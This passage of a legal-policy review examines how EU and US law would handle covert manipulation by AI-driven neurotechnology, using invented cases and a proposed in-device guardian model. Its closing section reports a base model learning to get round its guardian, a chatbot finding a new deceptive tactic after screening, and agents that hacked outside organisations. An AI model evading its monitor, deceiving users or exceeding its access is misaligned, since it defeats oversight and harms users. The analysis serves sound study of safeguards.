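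Elizalde Carranza rightly objects that this example is about reading the brain, whereas the article is about changing behaviour. The game extracts a secret from the player, but the Commission does not describe any decision that the player makes differently, and the game does not change what the player believes or wants. The nearest real experiments Elizalde Carranza cites used people's brain responses to familiar things to infer facts such as which bank they used. Inferring such facts is a serious invasion of privacy but a poor illustration of manipulation. A better example would be a game that rewarded players for brain activity associated with liking a brand, and the Kyoto experiment on faces suggests how it might work.

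The European Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" to include manipulation that a system's maker did not intend. The system may have learned manipulative tactics from its training data, or found that they earned good ratings from users. The prohibition could therefore cover the headset that made a calm viewer restless in order to gain more minutes of use. Manipulation that is merely incidental is exempt if the maker took appropriate precautions. Companies will probably rely on this exception often, because almost any tactic that software finds by itself can look incidental to the people who set its goal.

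### A decision the person would not otherwise have made

The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority must show that the system can have this effect, using scientific knowledge and any information about what the system does in practice, but does not have to prove that a particular person's decision changed.

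The Commission uses a test from consumer law, based on how an average member of the targeted group would react. When manipulation is highly personalised, an authority may instead look at its effect on particular individuals. This individual assessment suits closed-loop devices, which adapt to each user.

For now, the requirement for scientific evidence would often help the defendant. The headband's maker could point to the failed attempt to repeat the experiment on bias and sleep, and argue that nobody has shown sounds at night change what people buy days later. The best evidence against the company would be its own sales figures, if it had played the jingle to a random half of its customers.

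The prohibition does not cover open persuasion, and consent can also matter. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of software that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The Commission does not consider such software manipulative if users understand that it uses these techniques and freely agree to it.

### Significant harm

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. In judging whether it is significant, the Commission would consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so the prohibition does not cover most manipulation that does a little harm to each of many people. A company with a million headbands in use might earn a great deal from the jingle even though no wearer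 lost more than the price of a few drinks.

Because the prohibition requires significant harm, it also does not cover secret influence that benefits people. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission would allow this because the temporary discomfort it may cause is not significant harm. Someone who believes in a right to mental integrity could reply that the chatbot still needs the smoker's consent. The Commission lists freedom of thought among the Charter rights behind the prohibitions, but not the right to mental integrity in Article 3.

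### The three invented cases

| Condition | Jingle during sleep | Retuned implant | Adaptive shopping street |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes, if a trained model detects deep sleep | Yes, unless it only follows fixed rules | Yes |
| Forbidden technique | Yes, subliminal | Yes, subliminal or manipulative | Probably manipulative |
| Distorted decision | Not shown by current evidence | Likely, since he uses the service more | Possible, if it changes what he buys |
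| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Possible, if he spends heavily or becomes dependent | Only if he overspends badly |
| Likely result | Not prohibited | Arguably prohibited | Usually not prohibited |

The implant's vendor might claim the exception for medical treatment. Recital 29 protects lawful treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. This exception covers relieving the man's depression but not making him enjoy a paid service.

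He may have a better case under Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Long-term severe depression can be a disability. This prohibition still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission accepts that harm which is minor for most people may be significant for a vulnerable person. The vendor would probably reply that it exploited his implant, not his illness. But he has the implant only because of the illness, and the update works by adjusting the mood that the implant was supposed to treat.

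The shopping street example resembles another of the Commission's, in which an advertiser secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but Article 5(1)(a) prohibits it only if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A man who buys one jacket he did not need has not suffered significant harm.

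### What if nobody makes a harmful decision?

Article 5(1)(a) protects people from the consequences of decisions they were manipulated into making. It does not protect the mind directly, so a device could change what someone perceives, feels or believes without violating the article.

Suppose an update to a sleep headband leaves its wearers anxious for weeks. The harm may well be significant, but the Commission says it must result from distorted behaviour, and here it comes directly from the device rather than from anything the wearers decided to do. The General Product Safety Regulation would probably be more useful, because it requires consumer products to be safe for mental as well as physical health, whether or not the harm involves a decision.

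Beliefs are slightly better protected. According to the Commission, interfering with how people form opinions and beliefs can count as impairing their ability to decide. But the article still requires a decision. Someone who left a virtual-reality film falsely remembering soldiers at a protest, and never acted on it, would have no claim. If the false memory changed his vote, that would be a decision, but it would be hard to show that it had significantly harmed any particular person. The Commission mentions wider harm to society, but mainly as an addition to individual harm.

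When software manipulates perception, it can be unclear whether the user made a decision at all. Headset software that secretly turned a user towards a staircase could injure him badly. But he would think he was walking straight ahead, so he would not have decided to go near the stairs.

### Is the Act enough?

Elizalde Carranza thinks the Act may cover enough of the risks to make new neurorights unnecessary. He accepts that it does not regulate neurotechnology itself, but it regulates the AI that increasingly runs it. Besides manipulation, he considers the Act's prohibitions on inferring emotions at work or in education, on sorting people by traits such as political opinion from their biometric data, and on predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. All of these could apply to brain recordings. The Commission mentions EEG when explaining the prohibition on inferring emotions. That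 prohibition does not require significant harm, so an employer who made staff wear EEG headbands to monitor their feelings would break the law unless it had a medical or safety reason.

Colarocco (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, a commentary for Bocconi University in Milan. He identifies three gaps. First, the prohibition covers only AI systems, so a company could avoid it by tuning an endlessly scrolling feed through ordinary trials on its users. Second, the strongest data-protection rules cover listed types of sensitive data, but not the psychological profiles that companies infer from everyday behaviour. Third, the EU's cybersecurity law for connected products treats a brain implant much like a thermostat, although hacking an implant may violate a person's body and mind.

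Colarocco would ban manipulation based on its effect on people's autonomy, whatever technology it uses. He also wants stronger protection for inferred profiles, a constitutional right to control one's own mental processes, specific rules for neurotechnology products, and new criminal offences. He says the Commission could use an existing power to update the list of prohibited practices, but this overstates the Commission's power. Article 112 requires it to review the list every year, but only new legislation can change the list.

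Elizalde Carranza shows convincingly that the Act applies to neurotechnology, but the Act can apply to a device without prohibiting it. He recognises part of this problem, noting that psychological harm may take time to appear and that its significance is hard to judge. He also relies on experiments such as one that made mice drink by activating the brain pattern for a picture. Such experiments would be weak evidence against the maker of a headband.

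Colarocco is right that the mind remains exposed, but in the three invented cases the gap he puts first matters less than the harm threshold. The prohibition requires both manipulative means and harm, although he says it targets only the means. Even if all three companies were using AI systems, most of what they do would still be lawful, because the harm to each customer is too small.

### Consumer, platform and data-protection law

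The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, would protect the woman with the headband better. It applies to any technology and does not require significant harm. An authority has to show only that a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have made. Buying a drink is clearly such a decision. The Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that even deciding to enter a shop counts, so opening the vendor's wellness service might count too.

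EU law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. People are not observant or circumspect while asleep, and an authority could reasonably treat this as a reason to find the practice unfair. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

The directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into operating in a particular way. Consumer law would not apply, but the AI Act could. The same would be true if a political party played slogans to sleeping voters.

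A separate EU law bans subliminal advertising in television and on-demand video, with no need to prove harm. It regulates media services, so it probably would not apply to a sleep headband, but it shows that the EU has been willing to ban hidden advertising as such.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act would add little. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. A platform is a service that publishes material from its users, such as a social network or a marketplace, so the makers of the headband and the implant are not covered. The shopping street might be covered if other companies sold their goods there. Even then, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the consumer directive or data-protection law already covers.

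The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data fairly, even when the harm from unfair processing would not be serious. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Europe's data-protection authorities have treated manipulative design as unfair processing. In one case, they found that TikTok had nudged children towards settings that made their accounts public. TikTok has challenged the decision in court.

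All three invented companies use personal data to choose or time what they do to the user. The woman let the headband record her EEG to improve her sleep, so using those recordings to time an advertisement would be hard to defend as fair. But if the headband played the jingle at three in the morning without using her recordings, the GDPR would give her little protection.

### Rules for brain stimulators

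The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to depression implants and requires an independent certifying body to approve changes that could affect their safety or performance. The vendor might argue that it did not need approval because the new settings stayed within the range the man's doctor had allowed. The certifying body checks whether a device is safe and does what its maker promises, and may never consider who profits from a slight change in the patient's mood.

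Since 2023 the regulation has also applied to some brain stimulators that people use for wellness or mental performance instead of treatment, specifically those that send electric currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022) requires makers to identify and reduce risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, generally to have clinical data on safety, and to explain the expected effect in terms consumers understand. A company that used such a device to secretly make people more willing to spend would struggle to meet that last duty. Under a 2023 amendment, some products already on sale before June of that year may stay on the market until the end of 2029 while their makers complete clinical studies and certification.

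These rules do not cover every way of acting on the brain. The 2022 regulation excludes implanted stimulators. The rules also appear not to cover headbands that play sounds or ultrasound wellness devices of the kind Merge Labs might build, since ultrasound is a mechanical wave, not an electromagnetic one. According to *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, no country has clear and specific rules for non-medical implants, and non-medical devices that only read the brain come under general product-safety and liability law.

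The Commission chose the highest risk class for the stimulators that the law does cover, and many researchers think this was a mistake. *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices* objects that devices worn on the head are now in the same class as implanted ones, and warns of damage to research and treatment. A company that makes stimulators complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. In her *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, she found that the Commission had relied on a list of sources from six governments, mostly dating from 2013 and 2014, without checking whether they reflected the latest research. She asked it to check, but did not rule on whether the classification was right.

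The dispute is about physical and mental safety, not manipulation. It has left the EU with its strictest consumer rules for devices that send weak currents through the scalp, which have modest effects on mood, and much lighter rules for headsets that control nearly everything a user sees.

### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices*. Fines became available on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to choose their enforcement authorities. Elizalde Carranza gives the August date for the prohibitions in his introduction, but the correct date later in the article. The prohibitions had legal effect even before fines were available. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes another of the Act's recitals, according to which lawmakers wanted the early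 start partly so that the prohibitions could influence other proceedings, such as civil cases.

National authorities enforce Article 5 against AI systems, and anyone may complain to them. The Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that in July 2026 the Commission announced a new enforcement team of 38 people and listed harmful manipulation among the risks that its rules cover. But the first big case, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. If that is the rules' first test, nobody yet knows how an authority would apply the manipulation prohibition to any AI system, let alone to a brain interface.

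The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 5(1)(a), but it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties, such as risk management and human oversight, are part of the protection Elizalde Carranza relies on. Once they apply, they will cover most AI systems that infer emotions, possibly including the shopping headset.

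The Omnibus also added two prohibitions to Article 5, both about sexual imagery (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). One has applied since 2 December and forbids AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It does not require proof of significant harm or a distorted decision. A rule against altering someone's mood or preferences without consent could take the same form, but it would have to clearly define the changes it covers, which is harder for moods than for images.

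The next opportunity is the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law aimed at problems such as manipulative and addictive design. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants the Act to treat vulnerability to manipulation as something all users share to varying degrees, rather than a feature of particular groups. The think tank also wants people to be able to sue together using population-wide evidence when individuals can't prove what caused their own harm. That would help the headband's customers, because the only sign of the jingle's effect might be a small rise in sales among the thousands of people who heard it.

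## What do United States consumer, device and neural-data laws cover?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's prohibition on manipulation. An American whose headband or implant manipulated them would have to rely on consumer law, medical device rules, or state privacy laws that cover brain recordings. Consumer law fits covert manipulation best, although it does not mention the brain. The state privacy laws mostly regulate who may collect and share brain recordings.

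### Hidden influence as a deceptive or unfair practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would probably affect their choices.

The headband's maker advertises better sleep and does not mention its contract with the drinks company. Many customers would have bought a different headband if they had known, so the omission is probably deceptive. The FTC would not have to show that the jingle changed what anyone drank, because the relevant choice is whether to buy or wear the headband. The evidence that sounds during sleep can change preferences is weak, which would help the maker under the AI Act but not against an FTC deception claim.

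The implant's vendor also hid something its patient would have wanted to know. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC cannot regulate medical devices directly, because that power belongs to the FDA. The FTC could still object to what the vendor told its customers or left out. The case against the shopping street is weaker. The user knows he is in a shop, so the FTC would have to show that he would have behaved differently had he known the street was reacting to his glances.

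A sentence buried in the terms of use would not defeat a claim of deception, but a clear warning before purchase usually would. The FTC would then have to argue that the practice was unfair. By statute, an unfair practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional and other subjective harms ordinarily do not count. The European Commission, by contrast, requires significant harm to each individual.

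A sleeping headband wearer cannot avoid a jingle, but her injury is harder to identify if she pays a normal price for a drink she enjoys. Past cases have involved more obvious losses. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that led Fortnite players to buy things by mistake, whereas the headband wearer bought the drink on purpose. The man with the implant has a better claim, particularly if he spent a lot on the wellness service, because he could not avoid a change he could not feel.

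Federal regulations on alcohol advertising might apply to a beer jingle played to people while they sleep. The regulations forbid subliminal techniques, which they define as very brief images or sounds that people cannot perceive at a normal level of awareness. But the rule was not written with sleepers in mind, and a jingle may last too long to count as very brief.

The FTC's main weakness is enforcement. It proceeds case by case and generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Only the FTC can enforce that section, so customers have to sue under state consumer laws. According to *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the FTC Act also does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or let people see and delete their data. It is harder to catch a company breaking its promises if it makes none,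 and the advisory cites a 2024 Neurorights Foundation survey of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, 60% of which told customers nothing specific about their neural data.

### Medical devices and the wellness exception

The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. Brain implants for treating disease normally face the strictest review. The maker must provide evidence that the implant is safe and effective before selling it, and must seek approval for later changes that affect its safety or effectiveness.

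The depression implant's vendor could argue, as it might in Europe, that an update within the permitted range needed no approval. The FDA's better argument would be that the update changed the implant's intended use. The agency approved the implant to treat depression, not to make a paid service more enjoyable, and it can infer a new intended use from a company's conduct. An internal sales target for the update would be useful evidence.

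FDA approval can make it harder for a patient to sue over a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe or ineffective. A patient harmed by a device update would have a better chance if he could show that the update departed from what the FDA had approved.

Most sleep and meditation headbands never go through FDA device review. Under its general-wellness policy, the FDA does not enforce its device rules against products sold only for purposes such as relaxation or better sleep, as long as they pose little safety risk and are not implanted. The FDA revised the policy in January 2026 to cover more wearables that estimate readings such as blood pressure for wellness purposes, but it kept these conditions. The 2019 version listed a neurostimulator for improving memory as too risky to qualify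 because of its electric current. A headband that plays sounds avoids that risk, but it would become a medical device if its maker advertised it as a treatment for insomnia.

The neurologist Pauzauskie (2024) counted at least 30 unregulated consumer devices, mainly headsets and headbands, that collected medical-quality EEG or similar data. Some newer products also respond to what they record. Davis Wright Tremaine describes NextSense's Smartbuds, earbuds launched in February 2026 that measure EEG and play sounds to deepen sleep. If a company secretly added an advertising jingle to such a product, the FDA probably still would not review it, because the agency's wellness policy covers physical safety and does not consider who benefits from a sound.

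### Six states, several definitions

Colorado passed the first state law on neural data in 2024. Five states had such laws by July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed a bill on 2 September. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for the Neurorights Foundation, quotes the definitions in the first four laws.

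| State | In force from | What it protects | Main duty on companies | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Get consent | Covers only data for identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Let people see, correct, delete and limit use of data, and opt out of its sale | Excludes information inferred from non-neural sources |
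| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Get consent, with separate consent for some uses and transfers | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Get consent | Excludes the peripheral nervous system |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal sensitive facts | Get consent and process only what is necessary | Exempts many small companies |
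| Vermont | January 2028 | Neural data | Get consent, limit purposes and assess risks | Only the attorney general can enforce it |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a law covers a product. Connecticut's law does not cover Meta's wristband, because the wristband reads a muscle signal, not one from the brain or spinal cord. In California, coverage depends on whether a muscle signal counts as a measurement of the peripheral nervous system. Montana's law includes peripheral nerves but excludes "motor activity", so a lawyer could argue either way.

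Colorado's law treats neural data as a type of biological data, a category limited to data that companies use, or intend to use, to identify someone. This narrows the law's seemingly broad definition of neural data. The uses most likely to interest a manipulator are inferring emotions and seeing how people react, and the law does not cover brain data that companies collect for those purposes, as Fortune (2024) reported when the governor signed it.

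California's exclusion matters most for the headset. If software infers from EEG that a jacket has caught the user's attention, the law treats that information as neural data, but not if the software infers it from his eye movements, although the state's ordinary privacy rules still apply. Delaware's rule is broader. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, inferences from any source count as sensitive if companies use them to reveal or identify something in a listed category, such as a health condition. Liking a jacket is probably not in any of those categories, so even Delaware's rule may not protect the user.

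The headband's wearer would have more protection in some states than in others. In Connecticut, consent to EEG recording for better sleep would probably not cover using the recordings to time advertisements. In Delaware, the company would also have to show that this use was reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose it had disclosed, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. A Californian could tell the company to limit its use of her recordings, but she would first have to suspect how it was using them. In Colorado, the neural-data provision would probably not apply, because the headband doesn't use the wearer's EEG to identify her.

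A start-up could fall outside Delaware's law, which generally applies to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. Connecticut's law applies to any business that controls sensitive data (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*).

### What these laws say about altering a mind

These laws cover very little. A consent rule can apply to the jingle if the company uses EEG to time it, but the company could avoid the rule, and perhaps the GDPR, by playing the jingle at a fixed hour. The implant's vendor might not need neural data either, because it could choose the new settings by checking how long patients spent on the wellness service after each update. The current would change a patient's mood without the company collecting any new information from his brain.

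Montana's law defines neurotechnology more broadly than most, including devices that alter the nervous system's responses. Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025) reports that the legislature believed neural data could be used to manipulate brain activity. But lawmakers put the rules in a genetic privacy statute, which regulates what companies do with information.

Vermont has recognised a right against manipulation itself. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 May, gives everyone a right to protection from unauthorised "manipulation of an individual's brain activity" and from unauthorised changes to mental functions "critical to personality". These rights resemble the proposed rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity. However, the Act defines none of these terms, gives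 companies no duties and sets no penalties. An advisory council is due to recommend definitions and protections by 15 January 2027. The council will also have to fix the right to protection from "neurotechnological interventions of the mind", which is not limited to unauthorised interventions and, taken literally, would cover deep brain stimulation that a patient had asked for.

According to Cooley's (2026) survey of that year's proposals, the original Vermont bill would have banned using a BCI to bypass someone's conscious decision-making without specific written consent. The maker would have needed consent for every category of action the device performed, and consent obtained through a bypass would not have counted. The rules could have been enforced through penalties of $10,000 per violation and consumer lawsuits. Pauzauskie (2026), in *Written Testimony*, called the rule on consent "a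 profound and necessary safeguard". The rule addresses the problem of an implant that alters its user's wish to keep it.

The bill still would not have covered much of what worries its supporters. It defined a BCI as a device for interacting with a computer by brain activity alone. A depression implant does not do this, so its vendor would have had a good defence. The bill defined a bypass as the use of electrical or optical stimuli without the person's awareness. This left out sound and ultrasound, so the jingle would have been lawful under this rule. Light from a headset's display might literally count as an optical stimulus, although the drafters were probably thinking of light aimed at neurons.

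Minnesota's SF 1240 would likewise have restricted technology that bypasses conscious decisions. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) listed the bill as pending in February, but Minnesota was not among the five states with neural-data laws in July. The state's two-year legislative session had ended by then, so the bill lapsed and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Other proposals target a particular use of brain data. Alabama's HB 263, as Cooley describes it, would stop companies from using people's neural data to market to them without express consent. An Illinois bill, SB 2994, contains a similar rule. Either bill would suit the headband case better than a general rule on sharing data, because it directly addresses what the company did wrong. Neither would help the man with the implant if the vendor relied only on records of how he used the service.

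A Texas law on manipulation by AI, in force since January 2026, covers only systems deliberately built or used to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. None of the three invented companies builds or uses such a system.

In Congress, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025, or MIND Act, would order a study but would not ban anything. According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, the FTC would have to report on what further powers it needs, where existing law has gaps and how companies should protect neural and related data. The think tank lists improper influence on people's emotions, behaviour or thinking among its concerns about the technology. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May 2026 that the bill had not advanced and was unlikely to do so in an election year. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

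Another federal bill, the proposed SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. The privacy group EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that the bill would prevent states from enacting stronger protections of their own.

### What the Constitution protects

The Constitution mainly restrains government, so the headband's wearer could not use the First Amendment to sue its maker. The Constitution would matter if a state required offenders to wear stimulators. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court said that the country's constitutional tradition rejects giving government "the power to control men's minds". But in *Sell v. United States* (2003), it allowed the government, in limited circumstances, to medicate a mentally ill defendant against his will to make him fit for trial. A state could cite *Sell* to defend compulsory stimulation,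 but would have to show that the treatment was medically appropriate and that no gentler method would work.

The First Amendment also protects companies' speech, which limits what legislatures can do about manipulation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected expression, and a virtual shopping street would probably have some protection too. Advertising has less protection than other speech, and misleading advertising has none. To restrict truthful advertising, a government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would materially reduce it. A ban on advertising to sleepers could fail this test, because the experiments provide so little evidence that such advertising works.

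In 1990, a Nevada trial judge held that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages, partly because people have a right not to receive speech they cannot knowingly accept or refuse. Two families had claimed that subliminal words on a Judas Priest album drove their sons to shoot themselves. The band won because the families had not proved that the words caused the shootings. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits a jingle played to someone asleep. Electrical stimulation conveys no message, so a state would probably have more freedom to restrict it.

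Privacy laws can also raise free-speech problems. Vermont once barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent, while letting researchers and others use them. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) because it singled out marketing and the companies that do it. The Court suggested that a law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances would have been easier to defend. Alabama's proposed rule on marketing might face a similar challenge, although it would protect consumers' own brain data, not records about doctors.

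### Should the rules depend on the data or on its use?

In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an essay in The Transmitter, José M. Muñoz of Harvard University argues that the law should focus on what people do with neural data. He thinks this would protect the people the data comes from without halting basic research. The current patchwork of state laws makes scientists' work harder, because a recording shared across state lines may fall under different definitions. Muñoz submitted arguments to Chile's Supreme Court in support of Guido Girardi, whose complaint against Emotiv was partly about how the company used his data.

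A second argument for this approach is that brain signals are only one way of learning about someone's mind. The man in the virtual street is no better off if the software infers his interest from his eyes instead of his EEG. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls laws limited to neural data insufficient for this reason and wants rules based on impact, whatever the technology. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) also want protection against inferences about mental states and health across technologies. Thomas Oxley runs Synchron, which would benefit from rules that did not single out brain implants, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

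Advocates of neural-specific rules reply that broader bills fail to pass. Collins reports that in all four states that had passed neural-data laws by 2025, lawmakers considered and rejected protecting data inferred from other body sensors. Protecting neural data had almost unanimous support, but each kind of sensor data had its own industry that opposed regulating it. She also considers the other sensor data much less sensitive. In June 2025, the American Medical Association similarly opposed any definition of neural data that includes inferences from non-neural sensors, which it said had their own regulatory needs.

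The political argument is strong, since neural-data bills have passed by wide margins, in California without a single vote against. A state can also protect neural data and some inferences from other sources in the same law, as Delaware has since done. The claim about the sensitivity of neural data is weaker, at least for consumer headsets, whose signals currently reveal less about what someone thinks than a conversation with a chatbot does. It is more convincing for implants and for recordings that companies may keep until better decoders exist.

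The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, favours rules that vary with context and risk. Its October 2026 paper on neurodata draws on a study of 16 companies in six countries. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the companies distinguished physiological recordings from conclusions about a person, such as an emotion a model infers from brain activity. Many were unsure how the law classified their data. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that the companies had dealt with medical-device regulators but rarely with data-protection authorities. He wants the law to treat neural data and the inferences from it as sensitive from the start.

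A rule about how data is used is better for preventing manipulation, because the same brain recording can help a headband deepen someone's sleep or help a company sell them a drink. A rule specific to neural data is still a useful early safeguard, since a company that never keeps a recording cannot misuse it later. The two rules could work together, as in Horiuchi's scheme. But a rule about data use does not cover a company that alters someone's mood without using any data.

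A duty of loyalty like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues want would cover that company. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" that owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this duty of loyalty would prohibit manipulating users. The implant's vendor would breach it by putting sales ahead of its patient, regardless of which records it had used. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that companies would then owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders. A supporter could answer that a doctor who owns a clinic also profits from unnecessary treatment, but the law still expects the doctor to put the patient first.

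## Which safeguards could prevent this kind of manipulation?

A duty of loyalty usually takes effect after the harm, because someone has to discover the breach and sue. The man with the retuned implant would not discover it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore want to build the duty into the device's software, which would block a disloyal action before it reached the user.

### A guardian model inside the device

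Bhattacharjee and colleagues start from the fact that users cannot check what a BCI does with their brain signals. If the decoder misreads a signal, the user may see only an action that looks roughly right, whereas a typing mistake is visible on the screen. Patients and clients also struggle to judge the work of doctors and lawyers, which is one reason the law imposes special duties on those professions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues borrow three of these duties. Loyalty means not putting profit or a third party ahead of the user, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's own decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

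The design uses two models. A base model decodes the brain signals and proposes an action, such as moving a robotic arm or sending a recording to a server. A separate guardian model checks each proposal against written rules based on the three duties, then allows, blocks or redirects it. The software runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that cannot send data out without authorisation. The paper proposes extending this isolation to the hardware, because a processor assembled from several suppliers' parts could contain a component that leaks data or alters results.

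The paper's main example is a robotic arm for a paralysed person. The brain shows preparatory activity before the person is aware of having decided to reach for something. A decoder rewarded only for speed might start moving the arm at that point, and so make movements the user had not decided on. The guardian would let the system use the early signal to become more responsive, but not to move the arm until the user consciously intended to move it. A similar rule for the depression implant could reject any setting that depended on whether the patient was using the vendor's paid service.

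Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would teach the guardian these limits by scoring its decisions in simulated cases, such as a request to share brain data, and training would reinforce the decisions they approved. The guardian would also learn from how professionals handle sensitive brain-related information, through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals behind observed behaviour. A written constitution of fiduciary rules would be a fixed check on what the guardian had learned.

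The paper is a design proposal with no prototype or experiment, and none of this has been tried on a BCI. Its methods come mostly from chatbots and do not transfer directly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which the paper cites as a model for the guardian, mainly uses written principles to train a chatbot, but the guardian would have to check a device's commands while the device was running. An implant also has little computing power to spare for a second model.

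A base model could find ways around its guardian if it kept learning while the guardian blocked some of its actions, because it would then earn its rewards from the actions the guardian allowed. Williams and colleagues' flight-booking chatbot found a new tactic in much the same way after screening stopped it from lying.

A guardian that judges one action at a time could also miss slow manipulation. In the headset example, no single loud scene harms the wearer, but the software chooses the sequence because it changes his taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want continuous monitoring to catch such gradual drift, including drift towards interpretations that increase engagement. They do not say how to measure a user's autonomy over several months.

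The opposite failure is a guardian that overrules its user. Suppose a patient wants to send her recordings to a research group that the guardian classifies as untrustworthy. Under the paper's proposal, the guardian would warn her and suggest a less revealing option, pause if she seemed confused or under pressure, and then let her decide. This is a sensible compromise, but if the device judges her confusion from her brain signals, it relies on another inference that she cannot check.

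The vendor of the retuned implant would also write the guardian's rules, and could change them in the same update that changed the implant's settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that developers may weaken safeguards under financial pressure, so they also propose outside protections such as independent review boards and enforceable legal duties. They draft an amendment to California's privacy law that would forbid a company from using neural data against the consumer's best interests. The amendment is narrower than a general duty of loyalty because it might not cover a vendor that relied only on records of app use.

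Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Duke, have since examined the recordings used to train brain foundation models. They argue that people have stronger claims to protection for these recordings than for text or images, partly because the recordings come from the body and have traditionally stayed within tightly governed clinics and laboratories. A guardian that checks a finished model is too late to protect people whose recordings were used to train it without their consent.

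### Matched cases and tiers of duty

Horiuchi's scheme would work from outside the device, by setting a company's duties and the practices it must not start. It begins with two cases in which an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. In the first, software calculates the score from brain signals recorded by a wearable. In the second, it uses the applicant's writing and old posts. The score's accuracy, the employer's decision and the time the employer keeps the score are the same in both cases. The applicant faces the same problem in each, but a law limited to neural data covers only the first.

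Horiuchi then adds one feature at a time to the brain-signal case. If the sensor is invasive, the company also has duties about bodily safety and removal. If the device is closely integrated with the body, the company must maintain it and provide a way to stop using it. If the device works in a closed loop, it must have an emergency stop and a way to restore earlier settings. The extra duties therefore follow from what the device does to the person, and using signals from the brain does not by itself add any.

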